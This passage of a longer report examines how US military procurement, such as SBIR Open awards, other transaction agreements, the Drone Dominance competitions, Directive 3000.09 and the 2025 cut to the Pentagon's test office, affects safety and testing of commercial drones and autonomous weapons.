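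Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, also said the company was talking to almost every national security body, including the Department of Homeland Security. The department said it had no contract or trial with the company, according to *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026). Reporters could check the claims about contracts because the government publishes its spending, but a claim that a robot performed well in a war zone is much harder to check without published test results.

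## Air Force research contracts opened to commercial firms

A US Air Force research programme offers better evidence of how military money affects a typical supplier than the histories of Fairchild, iRobot and Unitree, which each concern a single company. The programme ranked thousands of applicants by score, so economists could compare those who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. They measured contracts, investment and patents, but not safety.

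Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme in 1982. Eleven federal agencies spent $3.11 billion through it in 2018, including $1.32 billion from the Department of Defense. A firm first competes for a small Phase 1 award to show that an idea is feasible, and may then apply for a larger Phase 2 award to build a prototype. None of the projects is classified. The firm needs a separate contract to supply the armed forces afterwards.

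The Air Force traditionally specified what it wanted in "Conventional" topics, one of which asked for a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added "Open" topics, which let firms propose any technology they thought it might need. It deliberately sought spin-on by encouraging firms to adapt something they were already developing for civilian customers. An Open Phase 1 award paid about $50,000 for three months' work ending in a report, compared with $150,000 for nine months under a Conventional award. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to offer at least one Open topic a year.

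### Firms on either side of the award line

Officials independently score each proposal's technology, team and commercial prospects, and the Air Force funds the highest totals until the money runs out. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) gives most weight to firms close to the award line. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because winners had stronger proposals and stronger firms might have prospered anyway.

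Suppose there is money for ten awards, and the tenth-ranked firm scores 81 points and the eleventh 80. A one-point difference is weak evidence that one company is better, and a slightly larger budget would have funded both, so winning near the cutoff is almost a matter of luck. If firms just above the cutoff later do much better than firms just below it, the award is the most likely reason.

This reasoning would fail if officials could move firms they favoured above the award cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no cluster of firms just above it. They also checked 11 pre-award characteristics, such as earlier patents and defence contracts, and none changed abruptly at the cutoff.

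Their main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,056 applied to Open topics and 1,227 to Conventional ones. The table shows how much winning changed a firm's chance of each outcome by January 2023.

| Outcome | Average for the whole sample | Effect of a Conventional award (percentage points) | Effect of an Open award (percentage points) |
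|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR, over $50,000 | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| At least two more SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

Conventional awards brought firms no measurable gain except more SBIR awards, and the evidence for that is weak in this sample. Open awards helped firms reach military customers and private investors. Howell and colleagues suggest that a firm can use even a small award to show investors that a very large customer is interested. Few winners grew as much as Anduril, a start-up that makes military hardware and software, which won its first US government contract through an Open topic in 2019 and had at least $756 million in defence contracts by 2023.

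The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The sample includes 328 Conventional competitions but only six Open ones, so the Open estimates depend on six award lines. For defence contracts, the gap between the two kinds of award is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 39. Among firms within two places of a line, the gap was 17 points, and by one test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The results for venture capital and patents were more robust.

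The study also treats any later defence contract as a sign that the military adopted the firm's technology, although the contract may be for something else. Of the study's four authors, Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell was an unpaid adviser to the Defense Department while she did the research.

### Whether openness or the applicants made the difference

The award line supports a causal claim about the effect of winning within each programme, but it does not by itself show that Open topics work better, because firms chose which kind to enter. Before applying, 9.7% of Open applicants had raised venture capital, compared with 2.3% of Conventional ones, so selection could explain some of the difference in results between the programmes.

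Howell and colleagues found that adjusting for a firm's age, size and field of technology changed the results little. They also studied 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional topic before trying an Open one. For these firms, winning an Open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points, but the effect on venture capital was no longer clear after the same adjustments.

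Another test used only Conventional topics, going back to 2003. Winning under a narrowly specified topic reduced a firm's chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points, while winning under a looser one raised it by about 4. Together, these tests are good evidence that openness itself matters. In a worst-case calculation, though, unmeasured differences between applicants could account for about half of Open's advantage in contracts and venture capital.

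The study's closest measure of publication is patents, which are public. The increase in patents is some evidence that Open awards led firms to disclose more about their designs. It doesn't show whether they disclosed more about their products' faults, because a drone maker could patent a new rotor and still keep every crash report private.

### Public and private money for defence research

Military spending could also crowd out private research, for example by drawing engineers away from civilian projects. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, looked for this effect in data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on firms in France. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is. The economists therefore used predicted changes in defence research,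 since defence budgets tend to follow wars and politics rather than an industry's prospects.

They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5 to 6% more privately funded research on average. For example, if the government spent $100 million on research in an industry and companies spent $200 million, another $10 million from the government would lead the companies to add $10–12 million. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, and the extra research made firms more productive.

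This result is consistent with the poor record of Conventional awards because the cross-country estimate averages over all government-funded research, whereas the Air Force study covers small first awards within one programme. Neither study separates spending on testing from spending on new features, so a firm could raise its research budget by 6% and still spend less on safety.

Private investors have since put far more money into military technology. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) reports that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Bego puts all private defence investment in 2025 at more than $48 billion, but the source cited is a report from that August, so the figure can't be a final count for the year. The main causes were the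 war in Ukraine, which showed the military value of cheap commercial technology, and the promise of high government spending. The Air Force study stopped measuring outcomes in January 2023, before this boom, and a $50,000 award may matter less to investors who are already looking for defence companies.

### Agreements outside the standard rules

The Pentagon also reaches commercial firms through "other transaction agreements", which are legally binding deals other than standard contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Congress first allowed DARPA to use them for research in 1989, and later extended the authority to the whole department and to prototypes and production. The agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying, and several laws do not apply to them. Vadiee and Garland (2018), in *The Federal Government's "Other Transaction"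 Authority*, list the first three laws in the table, and the Congressional Research Service's *Other Transaction (OT) Authority* names the other two.

| Law or standard that does not apply | What it normally does |
|---|---|
| Cost Accounting Standards | Makes contractors calculate and allocate costs in a uniform way |
| Truth in Negotiations Act | Makes contractors disclose cost and pricing data |
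| Competition in Contracting Act | Requires agencies to hold open competitions |
| Contract Disputes Act | Sets a procedure for resolving disputes |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Protects confidential information about bids |

These laws are about money and fair dealing, so leaving them out does not directly lower a safety standard. But the Federal Acquisition Regulation also supplies standard inspection clauses, and an official who drafts an agreement without them has to decide which inspections, tests and reports to ask for. One agreement might require a hazard log as thorough as the one in MIL-STD-882E, while another might ask only for a demonstration.

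Pentagon spending through other transaction agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for buying software under one of the department's main procedures. GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in their use by December.

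GAO's evidence on testing is mildly reassuring. It examined 18 weapon programmes that had used the flexible agreements for prototypes, and ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for more development and testing before production. In one of the 18, the Army tried to extend the range of a self-propelled howitzer but ended the project after finding that the new turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing. The agreement did not stop the Army from finding this serious fault, and the usual explanation for the failure is immature technology rather than the type of agreement. However, the 18 programmes were not a representative sample, and GAO did not compare how much testing each kind of agreement paid for.

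GAO found worse problems with oversight. The Pentagon told Congress that 48 prototype agreements had led to standard production contracts, but GAO found that only seven of the 48 awards were. The department had committed $59 billion to agreements with significant participation by "nontraditional" contractors, but could not say how much of that money had reached those firms. In an earlier review, summarised by HSToday, GAO found that officials had awarded two of 11 agreements without the proper higher-level review. Some agreements let the supplier withdraw without the government's consent, which could leave troops with equipment that nobody is obliged to repair.

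Rights to technical data also affect safety, because an army that can't see a robot's source code or test logs may be unable to find out why the robot crashed. Companies have often cited intellectual property as a reason to avoid the Pentagon, and the agreements let them negotiate intellectual property terms. Federal rules in the eCFR allow some research agreements to include patent terms less restrictive than those of the Bayh-Dole Act, which normally governs inventions from federally funded research. GAO's 2025 audit covered how much the Pentagon used the agreements and how prototypes reached production, but not how much data the government obtained.

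### What commercial AI firms want from a contract

Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI firms. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting process. They preferred negotiable agreements that the Pentagon awarded quickly and that let them revise the product as they learned more. Fixed requirements and rules with no commercial equivalent put them off. Disputes over how the military may use a firm's AI have since become another obstacle.

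Bowne recommends greater use of other transaction agreements. Their flexibility could improve safety if engineers use it to fix faults they discover, or weaken safety if a firm uses it to negotiate away an inconvenient test. The survey also covered whether firms trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically and were comfortable with lethal uses of their technology. But managers answered it only once, so it can't show whether defence work changed their engineers' attitudes.

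### A study that could measure safety

None of this research measures accidents, hours of testing, withheld results or changes in what staff believe. The Air Force's award line could help to measure all four, but repeating the Phase 1 study with a safety questionnaire would probably involve too few firms to detect an effect. Suppose that 40% of firms keep a hazard log for their civilian products, and that winning a full defence contract raises the figure to 60%. An Open award makes such a contract only 11.4 percentage points more likely, so firms that won the award would differ from those that lost by about 2.3 points (0.114 × 20). Even a simple comparison would need about 7,300 firms on each side of the line to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, while the whole Phase 1 sample had 2,283.

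Phase 2 awards would be better to study because they pay between $300,000 and $2 million for a prototype and last one to two years. If winning one raised the share of firms with a log from 40% to 60%, a simple comparison would need about 95 winning firms and 95 losing firms. A study comparing firms just above and just below the award cutoff would need more. The Air Force would have to help recruit firms because it does not publish the names of those that lose.

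Researchers should collect the first data before the Air Force announces the winners, then repeat the collection every year for at least three years. They could use dated logs to measure hours of testing, count the test results and papers each firm publishes, and ask each firm what it held back and why. They could also ask engineers, in an anonymous survey, whether they would delay a release over a fault. The survey should continue to include people who leave their firm.

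Accidents are the hardest to count, because a firm with a better safety culture may report more of them. An independent laboratory could avoid this problem by buying the civilian product from every firm in the study and running the same trials on each, such as covering a robot's sensor with mud. To learn which contract terms matter, the Air Force could also require a randomly chosen half of the winners to keep a hazard log for the military prototype. If those firms' civilian robots then did better in the trials, the requirement would have affected the firms' engineering as well as their record-keeping.

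## Small commercial drones as weapons

Camera drones had several safety features before soldiers started using them, so their history shows what can happen to such features when a product gains military users. The best-known maker is DJI, a Chinese company that held 70% of the drone market, according to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*.

### Safety features that become liabilities

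Geofencing relies on the drone's GPS receiver. According to Fortune (2015), DJI's system compares the drone's position with a map of no-fly zones, warns the pilot through an app and stops the drone from entering restricted airspace. DJI (2025) says it was also the first company to adopt altitude limits, automatic return-to-home, obstacle sensors and remote identification, which lets the authorities identify a drone by radio.

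| Feature | Civilian purpose | Possible problem in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing | Keeps drones away from airports, prisons and government buildings | Blocks flights near a contested airport, or wherever false GPS signals put the drone inside a forbidden zone |
| Remote identification | Lets the authorities identify a drone and find its pilot | Can reveal the pilot's position to the enemy |
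| Return-to-home | Brings the drone back if it loses its controller or its battery runs low | Ends the mission when the enemy jams the radio link, and may lead the enemy to the crew |
| Altitude limit | Keeps drones below most crewed aircraft | Keeps the drone within range of rifle fire and restricts its view |
| Obstacle sensors | Help the drone avoid collisions | Can stop an attack drone from hitting its target |

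Soldiers avoid these features by altering a drone's software or by building one from parts that never had them. This can make the crew safer, since a broadcast that protects airliners in peacetime could get a drone pilot killed in war. But a modified drone is a hazard if someone later flies it near a civilian airport.

### Civilian drones and parts in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies used DJI's drones to find targets, and soldiers adapted some of them to drop grenades. Ukrainian volunteers and workshops also built attack drones from the motors, cameras and radios of hobby racing drones. Pilots of these "first-person view" (FPV) drones watch the camera's picture through goggles as they steer the drone into its target. In the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), Pete Hegseth wrote that drones had caused most of that year's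 casualties in Ukraine.

In March 2022 Ukraine's government asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using its products. DJI offered to geofence the whole country if Ukraine formally requested it, but said this would restrict every DJI drone there, including Ukraine's own. In April DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. It did not join the robot makers' pledge that October. It had already said that it did not sell drones for military use and that its distributors had agreed not to supply customers who clearly planned such use. Both armies still obtained DJI drones through resellers and volunteers.

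Manufacturers quickly changed their designs in response to feedback from the front. Because jamming cut the radio link between pilot and drone, they began to sell drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable as they fly. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*, the cable keeps the link and the video clear but adds weight and cost, can snag, and prevents the drone from circling back for a second attempt.

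Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who works on testing for a Pentagon drone programme, described a 45-day cycle in which battlefield feedback changes the requirements, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. That would allow about eight versions a year. Engineers can then fix a fault within weeks of a soldier reporting it, but each version spends less time in use before it is replaced, so a rare fault may never show up in testing.

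The people who fit explosives to drones face hazards that designers of camera drones never had to consider. Armies at war rarely publish accident records, but the Pentagon's rules are indirect evidence of what worries its officials. The rules define a "field-packable" warhead as one in which soldiers or other specialists insert the explosive and a blasting cap before use. Programme officials prefer warheads that arrive fully assembled.

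### DJI's change from blocking to warning

On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped blocking flights into restricted zones in the United States. Its apps now show official FAA maps and warn pilots who approach controlled airspace, but pilots can keep flying. They still need the FAA's permission to enter that airspace.

DJI gave several reasons. It had introduced geofencing in 2013, when there were few rules for drones and many pilots were inexperienced. Regulators had since mapped the restricted areas, remote identification had made offenders easier to find, and aviation authorities hold the operator responsible for obeying the law. *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* reports that the FAA told Popular Science it does not require manufacturers to install geofencing.

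DJI also told Newsshooter that the system had "always been an educational – not an enforcement – tool". That is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that its drones would not, by default, take off in or fly into sensitive locations. Verified users could unlock some of these places, but the software enforced the limit for everyone else.

DJI's announcement does not mention military users, and soldiers already had other ways to avoid the block. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* says it is unclear whether American restrictions on DJI influenced the decision. The restrictions are unlikely to be the main reason, because DJI had made the same change in Britain, Belgium, France and Germany a year earlier.

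MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, ranks engineered safety features above warnings, so by that measure replacing the block with warnings weakened the protection. The change may have helped people with permission to fly, such as rescue crews who previously had to unlock a zone. Comparing the share of drone flights that entered restricted airspace before and after the change would show whether the warnings work as well as the block did.

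In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission barred new foreign-made drones from sale in the United States on national security grounds. American civilians may therefore buy more drones from domestic firms, some of which depend on military orders. If so, the military's design preferences could begin to affect civilian products.

### The Pentagon's drone policy of July 2025

In a memo of 10 July 2025, Hegseth told the armed services to treat small drones more like ammunition than aircraft. The memo covers drones in the Pentagon's Groups 1 and 2, which weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kg). Hegseth called for every squad to have cheap, expendable ones by the end of 2026.

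The memo rescinded two policies. A 2021 policy set procedures for following a 2020 law that restricts drones and critical parts from certain foreign makers, especially Chinese ones. A 2022 policy covered exceptions to the requirement to buy from an approved list, including when a unit could use a government purchase card. An official told Breaking Defense that the two policies had been "overly restrictive and burdensome". The 2020 law remains in force.

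| Decision | Who may make it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, test and train with a small drone | A colonel, Navy captain or equivalent | It complies with the law on foreign parts and stays off the Pentagon's networks |
| Test an unarmed autonomous drone | The same officer, with the base commander | The test takes place in a controlled environment |
| Approve a large purchase of American drones | The first general, admiral or equivalent civilian in the chain of command | Testing comes first, and the drones comply with the law |
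| Certify a drone from a permitted foreign country | Any of several named agencies | The agency responds within 14 days |
| Arm a small drone | A weapons board | The board responds within 30 days |

The Blue List contains the approved drones, components and software. It had 33 drones in 2025, according to Paul Hastings, and the memo's goal was to add hundreds of American products. Units may fly a listed drone on any US military base. The memo also moved the list to the Defense Contract Management Agency, which checks samples to make sure suppliers comply with the law.

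The memo made flight safety rules much looser. It exempted small drones, "with few exceptions", from the services' requirements for airworthiness and for releasing new equipment to troops. It also removed these drones from the joint minimum training standards and let each service set its own. It called for battery certification within a week, and for software updates within hours of an automated security check. The Pentagon could relax its own rules on airworthiness and training without Congress, but the restrictions on foreign parts survived largely because they were written into law.

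The memo's new Blue List could improve safety because it is supposed to include user ratings, test results and lessons from training. If units record their crashes there, others could learn of a bad battery before it injures someone. But the memo says officials should be rated on "speed of delivery, flexibility, and responsiveness", and the safety of what they deliver is not among the criteria.

According to Paul Hastings, the Pentagon marked the attachment with these details as controlled information and did not release it. Fox News has posted a copy. A drone maker that read only the published memo would have learned of the new urgency, but not exactly which safety rules had changed.

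### The Drone Dominance competitions

The Pentagon is spending $1.1 billion on the Drone Dominance Program, which buys one-way attack drones in four rounds. Each round includes a competition called a Gauntlet, in which soldiers and other military operators fly the drones. The S2MARTS *Request for Solutions* (2026) describes the program as a commitment to buy at prices and quantities announced in advance, so firms know what they can win before they invest in a factory.

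Military trials let small companies test their drones against jamming, which many could rarely do on their own because such tests need approval from federal regulators. In June 2025 five firms took drones and radios to a range in Alaska for this purpose. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that for most of them it was their equipment's first flight outside a laboratory. Several struggled at first to hold targets or follow routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature, but some improved during the four-day event. Better resistance to jamming could also help civilian drones.

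For the second Gauntlet, 49 companies entered a qualifying event in Michigan and 19 qualified. About half already had products on the Pentagon's approved lists, according to *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry* (Terrill, 2026). Qualifying firms then had to deliver 120 drones on time to take part in the Gauntlet.

| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Fort Benning, Georgia, from February 2026 | Fort Carson, Colorado, late summer 2026 |
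| Long-range task | Find and hit a stationary target up to 10 km away | Identify and strike targets 5 to 20 km away |
| Close-range task | Search for and attack targets in an urban area | Attack inside and around buildings |
| Jamming | Not part of the test | A central part of the planned scenarios |
| Training for operators | Two hours | About three days, under the rules |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
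| Planned purchase | About 30,000 drones | About 60,000 drones |

Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall, won the first round with a fibre-optic drone, scoring 99.3 points. Neros, a Californian start-up, came second with 87.5. Evaluators measured strike accuracy, setup time and the time needed to find a target. The final ranking also depended on operators' opinions and each firm's ability to manufacture.

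*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that Perennial Autonomy won the second round's long-range contest and Neros won the close-quarters contest, which was ranked separately. The rules projected orders of 30,000 drones for each mission, at $4,500 per long-range drone and $3,500 per close-range drone, for a total of $240 million excluding warheads.

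Officials pointed out that all 11 platforms in the long-range contest reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones in the first round had reached 10 km. The drones probably did improve, but the comparison exaggerates how much. Firms had to attempt both missions in the first round but could choose one in the second, and the qualifier had already removed any long-range drone that could not fly 10 km. The result also doesn't show how often each platform reached 15 km, which a soldier would want to know to judge its reliability.

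### How far the scoring rewards safety

In the second round, basic safety was mainly a condition of entry. A drone had to demonstrate "safe and stable flight" and display whether its training warhead was safe or armed. Before the Gauntlet, each live warhead also needed approval from a joint weapons safety review, or an approved waiver. The published scoring categories were mission performance, operators' opinions, supply chain and production capacity. There was no category for safe handling, so a firm could not count on extra points for exceeding the minimum safety requirements.

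Reliability mattered more, because a drone has to launch to hit a target. Under the rules, advanced functions that worked reliably could also earn an advantage. Operators judged ease of use, and simple controls are usually harder to misuse. But the Pentagon did not publish its scoring method, so outsiders can't tell how many points a drone lost for a crash compared with a slow setup.

As a safety feature, a consumer drone that loses contact with its controller normally flies home, but the Gauntlet rules listed drones that continue the mission as being of interest. Continuing makes sense for a weapon whose signal is being jammed, but a mistaken choice of target is harder to correct once the operator has lost contact. The Pentagon has a separate policy for reviewing autonomous weapons.

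Safety had a larger role in a related competition for warheads. The Drone Dominance Program required a visible safe/arm indicator, a timer to keep the warhead from arming until the drone had moved away from its crew, and a way to end the mission or disable the warhead. Judges assessed safety as part of the technical design, which ranked above price. Winners received a $10,000 cash prize and a free government safety review worth about $500,000. The military thus paid directly for safety work that a start-up might have struggled to afford.

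The review takes about 45 days and covers the warhead and drone as one system. Burkardt's design cycle is just as long, so a firm could have a new version ready by the time reviewers finish the old one. A common connection between drones and warheads should reduce the need for repeat reviews, but a change to the drone's software or power supply could still affect the warhead.

The Gauntlet flights cannot replace this review, because they are too few to reveal rare accidents. Suppose a live warhead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding early per use. Even if all 1,858 flights had carried live warheads, the chance of seeing no early explosion would have been 83% (0.9999 to the power of 1,858). Under the rules, 60,000 drones would come with at least 27,000 live warheads, and if soldiers used each warhead once, they could expect two or three early explosions.

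Delivery deadlines may discourage firms from fixing faults they find late. Suppose the fifth-placed firm in the close-quarters contest discovers a battery problem in the second half of its order of 4,000 drones. That half is worth $7 million, plus $3.9 million for 1,200 warheads. If the repair pushed delivery past the five-month deadline, the 20% penalty would cost the firm about $2.2 million. A firm with a good safety culture would still make the repair. Late delivery is a real risk, since component shortages slowed deliveries by winners of the first round (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*).

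The rules also limit what firms can learn and publish. A public leaderboard shows the rankings, but losing firms get no debriefing, and the Navy office that manages the contracts controls all publications about the project. An engineer who found a dangerous fault in a common motor would probably need the Navy's permission before describing the tests at a conference. The government may share technical data among its own agencies, so military users could be warned about the fault even if civilian customers were not.

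Suppliers may have to provide more evidence of safety in the third round. The Pentagon plans to spend $450 million on about 60,000 more drones, DRONELIFE reported in October 2026. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* page lists documents for that round, including one on a software safety programme for armed drones and a guide to the data suppliers must provide for safety approval.

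## Uncrewed vehicles from new suppliers and the Pentagon's test offices

The Drone Dominance competitions test small drones in a few weeks of flying. A weapon of any size that picks its own targets must go through a longer series of tests and reviews, including some by officials outside the programme that would buy it. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its main independent test office to shrink to 30 civilian posts. That July, during a Navy trial off California, one drone boat ran into another and flew over its deck.

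### How an autonomous weapon wins approval

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If a sailor marks a particular speedboat on a screen and an armed patrol boat attacks it, the patrol boat is semi-autonomous, even if it chooses the moment to fire. If the sailor instead tells the patrol boat to sink any speedboat of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the directive does not count a model as a specific group of targets.

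| Stage | Who is responsible | What they have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| First senior review, before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Test plans and a first legal review exist. |
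| Developmental testing | The service, under the research and engineering office | The hardware and software meet the design requirements. Testers also look for behaviour nobody anticipated. |
| Operational testing | The service, with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approving plans for major programmes and others on its oversight list | The weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. |
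| Second senior review, before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Operators understand the weapon and can switch it off. Engineers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour. |
| After fielding | The service, with DOT&E directing extra tests | Software changes have not weakened critical safety features. |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the two senior reviews, as are supervised systems that defend ships, bases or drones by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the reviews for other weapons. All these weapons must still be tested, however the Pentagon buys them. But if a weapon skips the reviews and is not on DOT&E's list, the service that wants it largely decides how much testing is enough.

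The directive is mainly about attacks on the wrong target. It cites MIL-STD-882E for system safety and, like that standard, accepts some risk. Designers must reduce unintended attacks only to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, however autonomous, so ordinary safety rules apply to a driverless supply truck that runs over a soldier.

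Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, which meant by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

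NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says this once obscure document is at the centre of a Washington argument about whether the military has adequate safeguards for AI. Part of the dispute is over the definitions that determine which weapons need a senior review. CSIS, a think tank, wants the rules to treat a whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Software that links sensors to weapons would then presumably need review even if it fires nothing itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms, because people use "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

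### What autonomy adds to a test

Testers of a crewed boat can rely on the helmsman to handle unforeseen problems. Without a helmsman, the software has to detect the problem and choose a response, so testers have to examine its decisions as well as the engine and hull. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), this moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Military requirements are often too vague to help them. A requirement to "avoid other vessels", for example, doesn't specify a distance that testers can measure.

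AI components make this harder because engineers can't tell from the code how the components will behave in untested situations, and there are far too many situations to test at sea. Suppose ten conditions affect a drone boat, such as wave height, glare and nearby traffic, and each has three settings. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At 20 minutes a run, one boat would need about 820 days of continuous testing to try each combination once, and the next software update might make the results obsolete.

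The guidebook therefore recommends extensive simulation, along with trials that mix real and simulated vehicles. It also recommends assurance cases, which resemble the safety cases that UL 4600 requires for self-driving cars. It describes runtime assurance as well, in which a simpler program monitors the complicated one and takes over if it is about to do something unsafe. On a drone boat, such a program might cut the throttle whenever an object came within stopping distance. The guidebook's advice to test teams is not binding.

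A machine that does well in simulation can also do badly with people on board. DARPA developed a program that easily beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights, then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off and take control. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, said that many of the "novel behaviors" that had excited the developers in simulation were reasons for the pilots to shut the program off and end the test.

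The article says the program stopped performing as it had in the simulator, but Wallin's account suggests that it may have flown just as before, and that the difference was a pilot in the cockpit who found the flying unacceptable. The simulator scored victories but did not measure what a pilot would tolerate. Wallin does not say how often the pilots intervened, or whether the manoeuvres were dangerous or merely unfamiliar. An aircraft with no cockpit would have had nobody on board to stop the test. Wallin recommends involving operators from early development onwards, as does Ding.

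Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, expects AI updates to arrive within hours or days in wartime, too fast for a central test facility. He suggests training people in each unit to test AI. He also warns that fear of losing to China could lead the military to cut testing short, and that troops would then discover in battle that their systems did not work as intended.

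### The 2025 cut to the operational test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so a service can't simply overrule it. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop all "non-statutory or redundant functions". The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), allowed the office 30 civilian posts, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Hegseth put the existing senior executives on leave immediately and ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

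The order gave speed and cost as its reasons. An internal review had found that unnecessary functions were affecting the Pentagon's ability "to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems", and the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The order did not state how many people the office had before, and published figures differ. An official said it had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). A year later, GAO auditors counted 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order removed between 63% and 76% of the civilian posts or staff, depending on which figure is right.

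GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also breaks down the civilian posts by area. The area figures from before the cut add up to 89, not 126, and GAO's appendix does not explain the difference.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
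| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 posts, 50 percent more than the order allowed. Most went to space and cyber work. The land team, which had been the largest, had lost 15 posts and regained only one.

DOT&E also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributed the reduction to several factors, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. Even with the shorter list, the staff who assess individual programmes told GAO they had been assigned more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped the contract with the institute that stored it. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

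These employees have an interest in a larger office, and GAO's published findings do not link any faulty weapon to the cuts. The effect may take years to appear and will be hard to see, because the staff mainly fear that weapons will reach troops with shortfalls that no one has documented.

The staff also worry that the services could avoid operational tests by using the "middle tier" route, which lets programmes skip some of the usual steps to deliver sooner. GAO reports this as a concern, not as something it found the services doing. In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in 2024 to watch more of them.

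The public has lost information too. In a letter published in August 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), members of the House and Senate armed services committees called the cuts "costly and reckless" and wrote that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website by 31 July. The law requires an unclassified version, and removing reports that were already public was unlikely to protect any secrets. Outsiders know that Kessel Run's software had no dedicated operational test because DOT&E published its findings. The members also asked for the study behind the $300 million saving, and wrote that the Pentagon had offered no justification for the reorganisation as of May 2026.

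### The drone-boat trials off California

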